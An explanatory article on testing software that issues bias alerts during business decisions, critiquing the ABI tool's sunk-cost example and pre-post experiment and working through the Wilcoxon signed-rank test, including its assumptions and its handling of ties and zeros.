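# Evaluating AI tools that flag cognitive biases in organisational decisions

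## What does a tool that flags biased decisions do, and what would count as helping?

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of good reasoning. A manager whose sales forecasts are too high month after month is biased, and a colleague who has noticed the pattern can predict the next miss. If the forecasts missed widely but were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, that would be ordinary error rather than bias. The standard must be stated because nobody can call a choice biased without first settling what a good choice would have been.

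Two biases come up often in writing on business decisions. Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to influence later estimates, as when a rough cost guess from an early draft still shapes the budget a year later. The sunk-cost fallacy is treating money already spent, which no decision can recover, as a reason to spend more.

Some software now looks for signs of cognitive bias while a person is making a business decision. When it finds them, it displays a bias alert, a message telling the person that the decision appears biased, usually with an explanation. The alert is an attempt at debiasing, which means helping people recognise and counter a bias themselves. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024), a review of 100 experiments, distinguishes debiasing from choice architecture, in which someone redesigns the choice so that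 the less biased option becomes easier to take. The review divides debiasing into training, warnings and feedback. A bias alert is mostly a warning, but an explanation adds a little training.

Choice architecture can work on people who pay no attention to it, but Fasolo and colleagues point out that a warning works only if the people who receive it pay attention to it and are willing to revise their judgement.

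### Why organisations want an outside observer

The usual argument for having an observer flag biases starts from the claim that people cannot see their own. "We almost never catch ourselves in the act of making intuitive errors," Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011) wrote in *Before You Make That Big Decision…*, an article for executives. Their explanation is that intuitive thinking produces a coherent story without any signal that something has gone wrong. People know when they have failed at a hard calculation, but they feel nothing unusual when an estimate drifts towards an anchor, and experience does not help them notice.

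People are better at spotting biases in others than in themselves, so Kahneman and colleagues give the job to the executives who review a team's recommendation, with a checklist of 12 questions. In question 9, on sunk costs, the executives ask whether the team is overly attached to past decisions. The suggested remedy is to look at the investment as an incoming chief executive would, for example by asking whether someone who had not built a plant would now pay to expand it. The reviewers must be completely independent of the team, because a reviewer who helped shape the proposal shares the team's blind spots.

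Human observers also have drawbacks. They need training, they have biases themselves, and many organisations cannot spare or hire anyone for the role. Kahneman and colleagues warn that an insider whose main job is to criticise co-workers quickly loses political capital.

Ramos, Campos and Baião (2024) start from that list of drawbacks in *ABI Approach* (ABI stands for Automatic Bias Identification), and they built a program to replace the observer. They say one advantage of the tool is that a human observer's biases do not affect it. This is true in a narrow sense, because a fixed rule gives the same result for the same inputs every time. But people chose the rule, and any mistake in their standard of good choice recurs in every alert.

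The advantage is weaker still when the observer is a language model. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that 45 language models behaved in line with a cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of judgement and decision situations. Newer models show biases too. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) lists an anchoring effect for each of ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and smaller sunk-cost effects for those two. A model that anchors on a number can presumably still notice a person doing so, much as a human reviewer can, but it isn't neutral.

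### Three kinds of tool

Tools that flag biases differ mainly in what they examine, and this decides which decisions they can cover.

A rule-based tool examines the options and the choice. Its designers write down a pattern that a biased choice should fit, and the program checks whether the decision fits it. ABI, one such tool, needs every option in numbers before it can start, and it returns only a yes or no. It treats each decision in isolation. Sayão and Baião, in *An Ontology-based Data-driven Architecture for Analyzing Cognitive Biases in Decision-making*, proposed adding a stored history of decisions, so that software could learn which features of a situation tend to go with biased choices.

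An error-history tool examines a person's past mistakes. Suppose a sales planner forecast 110, 125 and 125 units in three months when customers bought 100 each time. The forecasts were 20% too high on average, and the program can report this figure before the planner makes the next one. *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*, by Balla and Setzer, describes a system in which the planner then decides how far to apply the feedback. An error-history tool suits judgements that people repeat often and can later check against the facts, but it is little use for a one-off decision such as a merger.

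Language-model tools analyse what people write. In *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Lemieux, Behr and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage of text and instructions describing the logical pattern of one bias or fallacy, and asked whether the pattern was present. Their six targets included confirmation bias (seeking and remembering only the evidence that fits a belief), circular reasoning and hidden assumptions. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave models a person's earlier exchange with a chatbot and some demographic facts, and the models predicted the person's next choice with mixed accuracy. Where such predictions are accurate, a tool could intervene before the person decides.

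Language-model tools have by far the widest reach, since almost every business decision leaves some text behind. They also have the loosest standard. A rule-based tool can check a choice against expected value, and an error-history tool can check a forecast against the true sales figure. The quality of a memo's reasoning is a less definite test of a decision, because a memo can argue in a circle for a sound decision or argue flawlessly for a bad one.

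### A worked case: the ABI tool

The example that Ramos and colleagues use concerns a small company with R$150,000 (Brazilian reais) available for investment. It has already put R$200,000 into developing a new product. The planned completion date has arrived, the project is behind schedule, and finishing it would take another R$50,000. An employee has to recommend one of two options:

- Option 1: cancel the project and lose the R$200,000 for certain.
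- Option 2: continue, with a 90% chance of losing the whole R$250,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing.

ABI's standard of good choice is expected value, the average outcome of an option with each outcome weighted by its probability. Cancelling means a certain loss of R$200,000. Continuing has a 90% chance of losing R$250,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing, which is an expected loss of R$225,000. Cancelling is better by R$25,000 on average, so by this standard the employee should recommend it.

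The person enters the options, with their amounts and probabilities, and then chooses one. The program applies its rule only after that choice, and it shows the alert if all eight of the rule's conditions hold.

| Condition | In the project example |
| --- | --- |
| The person chose option 2 | Continue |
| Option 1 has one certain outcome | 100% |
| That outcome is a loss | Minus R$200,000 |
| The main outcome of option 2 has a probability of at least 50% but below 100% | 90% |
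| That outcome is also a loss | Minus R$250,000 |
| The other outcome of option 2 is zero or a loss | Zero |
| The possible loss in option 2 is larger than the certain loss in option 1 | R$250,000 against R$200,000 |
| The expected value of option 1 is at least as high as that of option 2 | Minus R$200,000 against minus R$225,000 |

An employee who recommends continuing therefore gets an alert. The first screen contains a request to read carefully and a notice that the system has identified a preference "TO SEEK RISK". It also has a warning that the decision can be critical if the employee does not correctly perceive what may have influenced it, and a caveat that the alert took no account of other information and perceptions the employee had when deciding. Below this, the project description appears again with the chosen option marked. A second screen explains the preference for risk in terms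 of this decision.

The explanation comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. It describes how people choose between risky options, not how they should. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they started with or hoped for. When both options are losses and the larger loss is likely but not certain, the theory gives two reasons why people tend to gamble.

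One is diminishing sensitivity. Each additional real lost hurts a little less than the one before, so losing R$250,000 feels less than 1.25 times as bad as losing R$200,000. The other is that people give high probabilities less than their full weight, but give certainty its full weight. In an example from Ramos and colleagues, a 95% chance of loss affects the decision as if it were only about 85%.

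Invented figures show how diminishing sensitivity and distorted probability combine. Suppose cancelling means a certain loss of R$200,000, which causes 100 units of pain, and continuing means a 90% chance of losing R$250,000, which would cause 120. If the person treats the 90% chance as 80%, the expected pain of continuing is 80% of 120, or 96 units. This is less than 100, so the person continues. With the true probability it would be 108 units and the person would cancel, so in this example diminishing sensitivity alone is not enough to make the person continue.

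Ramos and colleagues also attribute the choice to loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please. That part of the explanation is doubtful because both options contain only losses. Loss aversion makes both more painful in the same proportion, so it does not change which one people prefer. It may still help explain why the sure loss feels so hard to accept.

The reference point matters more. To the employee, cancelling looks like losing R$200,000. A new chief executive would see that the money is gone either way, and that continuing means a 90% chance of ending up R$50,000 worse off than cancelling and a 10% chance of ending up R$200,000 better off. The expected value of continuing is still R$25,000 lower than that of cancelling, because changing the reference point does not change the difference between them. But described this way, the project looks like a poor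 bet, and few people would feel they were escaping a loss by taking it.

The rule has limits that affect everything a tester might later want to measure. Strictly speaking, it detects a preference for risk, and whether that preference is an error depends on the numbers. The last condition in the table can be met even when the expected values are equal. Ramos and colleagues include such a case, a choice between losing $9,500 for certain and taking a 95% chance of losing $10,000. Both options have an expected value of minus $9,500. The tool flags anyone who gambles, although by its own standard that person has made no mistake.

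The numbers are estimates. In the project example, the two options break even when the chance of total loss is 80%, since 80% of R$250,000 is R$200,000. If the true chance is 75%, continuing is the better choice and an alert based on the 90% figure is wrong. The tool cannot check the probabilities, and its designers assume that someone has estimated them properly beforehand. The rule also has no input for reasons, so an employee who wants to continue because the product would open a new market gets the same alert as one who cannot bear to write off the money.

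### From a correct alert to a better result

A company that buys such a tool presumably wants better results. Between the alert and the result lies a chain of five links:

1. The alert is correct: the decision was biased by the standard in use.
2. The person reads the alert.
3. The person recognises that the bias influenced their own decision.
4. The person changes the decision.
5. The organisation gains.

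Success at any of these can count as helping, depending on who is asking. For a trainer, recognition may be enough, particularly if it lasts and carries over to decisions made without the tool. Recognition has no obvious value to the company if it changes no decisions.

Losses at each step of the chain compound. Suppose 100 employees all recommend continuing the project above, at an average cost of R$25,000 each, or R$2.5 million in total. The tool correctly flags 70% of these decisions, 70% of the people flagged read the alert properly, 70% of those readers recognise the bias, and 70% of those who recognise it change their recommendation. Only 24 of the 100 recommendations change, and the company saves about R$600,000. This estimate leaves out any harm from false alerts, which are alerts on decisions that were sound by the standard in use.

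An alert may not help people who see it but don't think about it. In *Generative AI and cognitive biases in strategic decision-making*, Cristofaro, Giardino and Augier (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 273 business professionals worked on a market-entry decision. Biases were lowest among people who made intermediate use of generative AI, and the benefit depended on whether they questioned and compared its output or accepted it with little scrutiny. The AI was a general assistant that did not issue bias alerts, so the evidence is indirect, but people who click past an alert's explanation seem unlikely to benefit more than those who accepted the assistant's output with little scrutiny.

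Participants in the ABI experiment could read an alert and accept its description of them without regarding what it described as a fault. Of the 101 participants whom the tool flagged, 69 agreed afterwards that they preferred to seek risk. Ramos and colleagues measured awareness separately, by having people rate both options from 0 to 10 and counting them as aware only if they rated cancelling higher. By that measure, 62 of the 69 remained unaware. Some of them defended their choice by saying that entrepreneurs have to take risks.

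Recognising a bias may not change the decision. In the experience of Kahneman and colleagues, awareness of the effects of biases "has done little to improve the quality of business decisions". This is the judgement of three experienced observers, not a measurement, and it concerns general knowledge about biases more than alerts about particular choices. But the ABI study provides no contrary evidence, because it left outside its scope whether people decided rationally after the alert.

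People can also change a decision without recognising a bias. *GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 434 participants made decisions before and after a single exchange with ChatGPT. Biases influenced their decisions less after the exchange. A version of ChatGPT instructed to prompt reflection did not bring the extra benefit that the researchers had expected. If people improved mainly by reflecting on their own thinking, that version should have done better. They may instead have taken useful information or advice from the exchange. For a company the result may be just as good, at least while the advice is right, but a person who changes decisions on advice alone will follow a false alert as readily as a correct one.

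Even a changed decision may not bring a gain. The employee in the ABI example only makes a recommendation, which a superior can overrule. Kahneman and colleagues cite a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 major business investments, in which organisations that worked at reducing bias in their decision processes earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. This is encouraging evidence that less biased decisions bring better results, but those organisations probably differed from others in many ways, and the study was about whole decision processes, not alerts.

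Chance makes the last link hard to observe. If the company cancels 100 projects like the one in the example, it loses R$20 million. If it continues them all, it should expect about 90 to fail, at a cost of R$22.5 million. Following the alert is better on average, but in about ten of the 100 cases continuing would have cost nothing and cancelling lost R$200,000. Nobody can tell from one project, or even five, whether the tool helps. A tester has to follow many decisions to their outcomes or score each choice by its expected value at the time, which is much quicker but assumes that the 90% estimate was right.

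## What can a before-and-after test of the same people show?

The simplest way to test a bias alert is to measure people, show them the alert and measure them again. Researchers call this a before-and-after, pre-post or within-subject design. Each person serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer people than one that compares separate groups.

Suppose three managers rate cancelling a failing project at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and after an alert they rate it at 3, 6 and 9. The one-point gain is easy to see because subtracting the first rating from the second removes each manager's general attitude to cancelling. If a tester had instead compared three managers who saw the alert with three others who did not, existing differences between the managers could easily have hidden a one-point gain.

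The more closely people's second ratings follow their first, the fewer people a before-and-after study needs. Statisticians express this as a correlation, where 0 means that the first ratings do not help predict the second and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. At a correlation of 0.5, a before-and-after study needs about a quarter as many people as a comparison of two separate groups to reach the same precision, and at 0.8 it needs about a tenth.

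The other attraction is that nobody has to go without the tool. *A model for predicting utilization of mHealth interventions in low-resource settings* describes a test of a digital service for mothers in Kenya, where the ethics approval required a design that did not deny any participant the benefits. A company that has just paid for software may also be reluctant to withhold it from half its managers. In medicine, comparisons with the period before a tool was introduced were long the norm. An older review of hospital software, *Systematic review of clinical decision support interventions*, covered 78 studies, of which 61 made some comparison of this kind and only 12 were randomised trials.

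### The ABI experiment of May 2024

Ramos and colleagues tested ABI with a before-and-after design in an experiment they reported in May 2024. After six pilot tests, 193 people took part online, in Portuguese. They had only written instructions and no contact with one another.

Each participant played the employee in the delayed-project example and recommended either cancelling or continuing. They then rated each option from 0 (very bad) to 10 (excellent). Anyone who had chosen to continue saw the alert and its explanation, answered two opinion questions, and rated both options again. Everyone finished with a questionnaire about their background.

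Of the 193 participants, 154 gave answers that the researchers considered consistent. Among these, 53 recommended cancelling, so they saw no alert. The results cover only the other 101, who recommended continuing. They were well suited to the test because 72% held senior posts and 84 had a say in financial decisions, about half of those 84 for more than 15 years.

Participants scored 1 for awareness if they gave cancelling the higher rating and 0 otherwise, including for a tie. All 101 scored 0 before the alert, and eight (7.9%) scored 1 after it. Ramos and colleagues report that the change was statistically significant and call the tool's impact substantial, but a significance test cannot show what caused the change.

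One of the eight or so people whose views shifted does seem to have thought the matter through. Before the alert, this participant said losing all the money and time hurt too much. Afterwards, they said a heavy loss now could save more in the long run and leave time for another project.

The opinion answers look much better than the ratings. Of the 69 people who accepted that they were risk seeking, 62 stayed at 0. Sixty-nine people also agreed or strongly agreed that the alert had given them better insight into their decision. The published agreement figures are 81.2% for risk seeking and 85.2% for insight, but they count only people who agreed or disagreed, which leaves out 16 people on the first question and 20 on the second. As a share of all 101 people, agreement was 68% on each question.

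Nobody asked either opinion question before the alert, so the answers cannot show a change. Many entrepreneurs would say they like risk even if they had not seen the alert.

One opinion did correlate with changes in the ratings. Of the 12 people who strongly agreed that the alert had helped, five moved to 1, compared with three of the other 89. Ramos and colleagues conclude that it matters whether people understand their own decision process. But people who had just changed their minds would tend to credit the alert. Participants also answered the opinion questions before giving their second ratings, so someone who had just praised the alert may have felt obliged to show some effect.

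The researchers also suggest that the tool may suit training for people with no financial decision power or less than five years' experience with it, because those groups were more likely to improve. But only eight participants' results changed, so one or two people could create or erase that pattern.

It is unknown whether the eight would have changed their recommendation, though the full ABI process does include a later debiasing step in which the person confirms their first choice or picks another.

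Some experiments on risky choice have included this step. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider wherever the two conflicted. According to *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), 47% of the people with conflicting answers changed the choice to fit the rule, while 13% gave up the rule. These figures are not comparable with ABI's 7.9%, because the outcomes and participants differ. Nielsen and Rehbeck also compared people's choices with rules they had endorsed, whereas nobody asked the ABI participants whether they accepted expected value as a standard, and this difference probably matters a lot. An entrepreneur who rejects the standard can understand the alert and still have no reason to change a rating.

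### What "consistent" may have meant

Ramos and colleagues excluded 39 people, a fifth of the sample, from the analysis because their answers were not "consistent", a word they never define. The natural reading is that the ratings had to match the choice, so anyone who recommended continuing but rated cancelling higher was excluded. If so, this filter meant that everyone left in the group of 101 had to start with a score of 0.

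The filter may instead have removed careless or incomplete answers. In that case the uniform start is a real result, and none of the 101 people rated the option they had rejected above the one they had just picked. This is possible, since people tend to favour what they have chosen and a tie also counts as 0. But a few slips or second thoughts would be normal in a group that size, so the first reading seems more likely.

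On the first reading, a person who recommends continuing but rates cancelling higher counts as inconsistent before the alert and as aware after it. The filter would also have removed anyone who knew that cancelling was better on average but gambled anyway, perhaps for strategic reasons, even though these people would have been the clearest cases of awareness in the sample.

Whatever the cause, the identical first scores remove the design's main advantage, because subtracting the first score helps only when first scores differ. Here they are all 0, so the change equals the second score. The experiment therefore shows only that, after an alert, 8 of 101 people who had recommended continuing rated cancelling higher.

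### Other reasons for eight people to move

Those eight might have rated cancelling higher even without the alert. The researchers selected people who had made the risky choice, and all of them started at the bottom of a two-level scale, so no score could fall. If the alert irritated some participants into liking the gamble even more, their scores could not reflect it. Random changes could register only if they were towards cancelling, so the average score would tend to rise after almost anything, even a break with no alert.

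Selecting people for unusually high or low scores also leads to regression to the mean: when they are measured again, their scores tend to be closer to the average even if nothing has happened in between. This is because a score reflects partly a lasting view and partly a passing mood, so some people are selected because of their mood that day.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 people lean towards continuing and 100 lean towards cancelling, and each person rates the option they lean towards higher nine times out of ten. At the first rating, 90 of the first group and 10 of the second rate continuing higher. The tester selects these 100 people and asks them again, with no alert. Now 9 of the 90 and 9 of the 10 rate cancelling higher. Eighteen of the 100 seem to have gained awareness, although nobody's lasting view has changed. If the tester had also asked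 the other 100 again, 18 of them would have switched to rating continuing higher.

People do change their minds like this when they face the same gambles twice. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, analysed 91 choices that 142 people made on two occasions, and cite earlier studies in which people typically switched 20 to 30% of the time. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people choosing between lotteries switched 16% to nearly 30% of the time, depending on how hard the two options were to compare. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises experiments in which people also gave different probabilities for the same event on different occasions, with no new information.

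The rate for ABI was probably much lower, because participants rated the same two options twice, apparently in one sitting, and many must have remembered their first answers. Even a low rate could matter, though. If each person had a 5% chance of reversing their ratings just because they were asked again, about five of the 101 would do so on average, and eight or more would do so about 13% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, assuming that people reverse their ratings independently of one another.

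| Share who reverse when merely asked again | Average number of movers among 101 | Chance of eight or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5 | 13% |
| 8% | 8 | 56% |
| 10% | 10 | 80% |

The conclusion therefore depends on a rate that nobody measured. If the rate was 2%, repeated asking is a poor explanation for the eight, but if it was 8%, repeated asking would account for all eight without any effect from the alert.

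Asking for a first rating can also change what people think. Someone asked to rate the option of cancelling out of ten may consider it seriously for the first time, and may still be considering it when asked again. Evaluators would then credit the alert with an effect of the first rating.

Slow change in the participants, at least, is not a serious worry here, because ABI's two measurements were close together. It can be a large one in longer studies. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, cites a review in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before they had any treatment. Quantifying Health's *One-Group Pretest-Posttest Design* recommends a short interval between the two measurements for this reason. But a short interval also means that participants' first answers are still fresh in their memory, and that the result doesn't show whether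 awareness lasts until the following week.

Participants may also have changed their ratings to please the researchers. Right after the alert warned them about their preference for risk, they had to say whether they agreed with the warning, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for when they rated the options again. Experiments that confront people with their own choices share this difficulty, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the main approaches as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Working online with no researcher present probably weakens the wish to please, but doesn't remove it.

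The test could also have missed some of the alert's effect. People like to appear consistent, and the alert showed participants the problem again with their own choice marked, so some who had new doubts may have repeated their old ratings to avoid looking foolish. Still, the floor, regression to the mean and the wish to please all raise the count, so 7.9% is more likely to overstate the alert's immediate effect on this score than to understate it. This is a judgement about the design, and the published counts cannot confirm or refute it.

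### Repairs that need no control group

The standard remedy is a control group of people randomly assigned to go through the same procedure without the alert. If an organisation won't allow one, a tester can still run a much better test than ABI's.

The most useful addition is a second baseline. Participants choose and rate the options, spend a few minutes on neutral reading, rate the options again, and only then see the alert. The change between the two baselines shows how far ratings drift without the alert. The second baseline also lets regression to the mean happen before the alert appears. In the example of 200 people, 18 of the selected 100 would already rate cancelling higher at the second baseline. If the alert had no effect, about 18 would do so at the third rating too, and the tester would correctly find no net change.

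Testers have to interpret the two baselines carefully. *Writing group program reduces academic procrastination*, a study of 20 graduate students, counted a programme as working if the two baseline scores did not differ significantly from each other but the later score differed significantly from them. This rule is too lenient with so few people, because quite a large drift between the baselines can be statistically non-significant. It is better to check whether the later change is much greater than the change between the baselines, as *The Effect of Pythagorean Self-Awareness on Heart Rate Variability*, a study of preschool children, does. Neither method deals with participants' wish to please, since they still see the alert only before the last rating.

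A tester can also check whether the first rating itself affects people. Everyone makes a choice and everyone the tool flags sees the alert, but a random half skip the rating before the alert. If the two halves give different ratings afterwards, the first rating has had an effect. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* describes a larger version of this test, the Solomon four-group design, which adds two groups who never receive the treatment.

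Using a problem about a different project in the second test stops participants from simply repeating a rating they remember. Suppose a company has spent R$400,000 on a warehouse system and needs another R$100,000 to finish it, with a 90% chance of losing everything and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Every sum is double that in the ABI problem, so cancelling is again better, here by an average of R$50,000. Half the participants should get the warehouse problem first and half should get it second, in case people are more likely to gamble in one scenario than the other.

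The test would benefit from a problem in which continuing is the better choice. With a 70% chance of loss, the warehouse project has an expected loss of R$350,000 if it continues, against R$400,000 if it stops. People who understood the explanation should rate continuing higher, but those who only learned that the software tends to recommend cancelling will get it wrong.

Finer scores require no extra data, because they can be calculated from the 0 to 10 ratings. The tester subtracts the rating for continuing from the rating for cancelling and keeps the full difference. Someone who first rates cancelling 2 and continuing 9, then rates them 6 and 7, moves from minus 7 to minus 1, a large shift that ABI's scoring records as no change. Yet ABI's scoring counts someone as newly aware if they rate both options 5 and then raise cancelling by a single point. The finer score also shows when people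 become more attached to the gamble, which the floor had hidden. Ramos and colleagues collected the ratings they would need to rescore their experiment this way.

Finally, the tester should get second ratings from the people the tool did not flag. In the ABI experiment, the 53 people who recommended cancelling went straight to the final questionnaire without rating the options again. Their second ratings would have shown how often people switch away from cancelling when asked again, though these people are not a proper control group because they had made a different choice. If all 53 had first rated cancelling higher and 7.9% had then switched, about four people would have moved away from cancelling. That would cut the net movement towards cancelling from eight people to four, out of 154.

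## How does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test work on before-and-after scores?

The claim that the ABI alert had a statistically significant effect is based on a single p-value, 0.0039, from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Researchers often use this test on before-and-after scores, and it is simple enough to do by hand.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

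Suppose a coin lands heads in all eight of eight tosses, and the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A fair coin has a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so the p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004. This p-value is one-sided because it includes extreme results in only one direction. A two-sided p-value also includes eight tails, which is equally unlikely, so it is 2/256, or about 0.008.

A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure the size of an effect. In an example from *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* (Peres, 2025), sedentary people have blood glucose 0.3 mmol/L higher than active people. The p-value is 0.278 with 10 people in each group and 0.014 with 50, although the difference and the spread of the scores are the same.

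### A worked example

Suppose ten managers rate, from 0 to 10, how far money already spent influenced their recommendation, then rate it again after seeing a bias alert. Their scores change by +2, +1, 0, +3, −1, +2, +1, 0, +4 and −2.

The tester usually starts by dropping the two zeros, then ranks the other eight changes by size, ignoring the plus and minus signs, from 1 for the smallest to 8 for the largest. The three changes of size 1 would take ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets the average, 2. Finally, the tester restores the signs and adds up the positive and negative ranks separately.

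| Changes | Places in the order | Rank of each | Positive ranks | Negative ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| +2, +2, −2 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| +3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| +4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | | 29 | 7 |

The positive ranks sum to 29 and the negative ranks to 7. If the alert had no effect and the ratings changed only by chance, each of the eight changes was as likely to be down as up. Each change has two possible signs, so there are 2^8 = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value depends on how many of these patterns are at least as lopsided as the real one, with negative ranks that sum to 7 or less.

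| Who goes down | Sum of negative ranks | Number of patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 1 |
| One manager with rank 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two managers with rank 2 | 4 | 3 |
| One manager with rank 5 | 5 | 3 |
| All three managers with rank 2 | 6 | 1 |
| One with rank 2 and one with rank 5 | 7 | 9 |
| The manager with rank 7 | 7 | 1 |

That makes 21 patterns. Another 21 are equally lopsided in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 42/256, or 0.164. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence that anything changed.

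The usual effect size for this test is the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. It is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total, here (29 − 7)/36, or 0.61. It runs from −1, when every change is downward, to +1, when every change is upward. Under one classification that Peres lists, anything from 0.43 up is large. So the example has a "large" effect and an unconvincing p-value, which is common in small samples. Peres warns that such labels are rules of thumb and may not match practical importance.

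The correlation has no units, and a company would probably rather know how many points the ratings moved, which the Hodges-Lehmann estimate gives. The tester averages the changes for every pair of managers, including each manager paired with themselves, and takes the middle value. Ten managers give 55 averages, and the middle one is 1 point. For a 95% interval with ten managers, the tester sorts the averages and takes the ninth value from each end, which gives −0.5 to 2.5 points. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Ten managers are too few to tell whether the alert raised ratings by a useful amount or did nothing.

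This estimate should include the two managers whose scores did not change, and dropping them would raise it from 1 point to 1.5. The University of Minnesota's *General Instructions*, course notes on the test, warn that two standard functions in the statistical language R calculate the estimate and its interval wrongly when the data contain zeros or ties.

### What the test assumes and what it estimates

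The calculation relies on three assumptions. One is that the pairs of scores are independent, so one manager's change doesn't help predict another's. This assumption fails if managers discuss the alert with each other, or if a tester enters five decisions by one manager as if they came from five people.

The tester must also be able to rank the changes by size, which can be a problem with questionnaire answers.

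The remaining assumption is that, under the null hypothesis, the changes are spread symmetrically around zero, so that a rise of 3 points is as likely as a fall of 3. The 256 patterns are equally likely only if this holds.

The signed-rank test is a test of the median change only if the changes are symmetric. The median is the middle value when the changes are put in order. *The robusTest package* (2022), which accompanies statistical software, concludes that the test is not correctly calibrated for the median in general. However, many sources describe it as a test of the median. Penn State's *Lesson 20* introduces it as a test "for a median", and *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to assessing AI models, describes it as a check on whether the median difference is zero.

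The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give a small p-value even when the median change is zero. Suppose 31 people each give a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. Fifteen ratings fall, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15 points, one does not change, and fifteen rise, by 16, 17 and so on up to 30 points. The median change is zero, but the two-sided p-value is about 0.02 because the rises are all larger than the falls and so have the highest ranks.

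It doesn't test whether the average change is zero either. If 80 people's scores rise by 1 point and 20 people's fall by 4, the average change is zero, yet the p-value is about 0.009. This is because the test adds up ranks instead of points. Each fall is four times as large as each rise, but its rank is only about twice as high (90.5 against 40.5), so the 20 falls don't balance the 80 rises.

The test tracks the quantity that the Hodges-Lehmann method estimates. Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, describe it in terms of two people picked at random. If the average of their two changes is more likely to be above zero than below it, the test tends to find an increase. When the changes are distributed symmetrically, this quantity equals both the median change and the average change.

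Researchers disagree about how much asymmetry in the differences distorts the test's results. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) reports simulations in which the true average difference was zero, so a reliable test would give a false positive 5% of the time. When the simulated differences were skewed, the signed-rank test gave false positives 9% of the time with 50 pairs and 45% with 500. About a quarter of real comparisons between search systems are at least this skewed. The paired t-test, which tests the average change, stayed between 5% and 5.5%. The signed-rank test got worse with more data because a larger sample detects the asymmetry more reliably.

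Other simulations of search systems found that the signed-rank test behaves well. Urbano suggests this is because those studies drew both sets of scores from the same model, which guarantees that the differences are symmetric. If an alert has no effect of any kind and nothing else happens between the two ratings, "before" and "after" are just labels and the changes should be symmetric too, so a small p-value is fair evidence that something changed. But a company usually wants to know whether ratings rose on average, and Urbano's warning applies to that question, because an alert that helps many people slightly and annoys a few a lot could leave the average unchanged.

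A tester could first check whether the score changes are distributed symmetrically, but this check is unreliable in small samples. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning systems, says that strict use of the Wilcoxon test would require the check, but that passing it does not prove symmetry and that the extra test would need its own statistical correction. The tutorial follows common practice and skips the check. Plotting the changes is easier and usually more informative.

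The confusion comes partly from teaching. Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that a reader who relied on just one would have about an even chance of missing the symmetry assumption. Many of the books present the signed-rank test as the safe choice when data do not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Skew is one of the easiest signs of non-normal data to spot, so this advice leads people to use the test on skewed data, where it is weakest.

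### Unchanged people, ties and questionnaire answers

Rating scales produce many ties because scores can only change by whole points. The standard solution is to average the tied ranks, as in the worked example. Averaging changes which rank sums are possible, so the printed tables for untied data no longer give exact p-values. A computer can calculate them by going through all the sign patterns, at least in small samples.

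How to treat zeros, or unchanged scores, is more controversial. Wilcoxon's rule is to drop them before ranking. The statistician John Pratt noticed in 1959 that under this rule, raising everyone's change by the same amount can, absurdly, make the evidence for an increase look weaker. Pratt's alternative is to include the zeros when ranking and drop them afterwards, so the smallest nonzero change gets a higher rank.

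In the worked example, the two zeros take ranks 1 and 2, and the positive and negative sums become 41 and 11. The p-value happens to stay at 0.164, while the rank-biserial correlation falls from 0.61 to 0.58. *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the two rules and found that each is better in some situations. JMP's *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2021), a help page for a statistics program, specifies Pratt's method, while *TRIAGE* tells readers to exclude all zeros, so two analysts with the same data can get different p-values.

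Pratt's rule does not count unchanged people as evidence against an effect. Dey and colleagues show this with a study of a drug's effect on heart rate, in which 15 patients' rates rose, 3 fell and 2 stayed the same. They kept the 18 changes fixed, varied the number of unchanged patients, and compared both rules with their own version of the test, in which unchanged patients weaken the evidence that the typical patient changed.

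| Unchanged patients | Wilcoxon's rule | Pratt's rule | Version that counts zeros against a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.041 |
| 22 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.213 |

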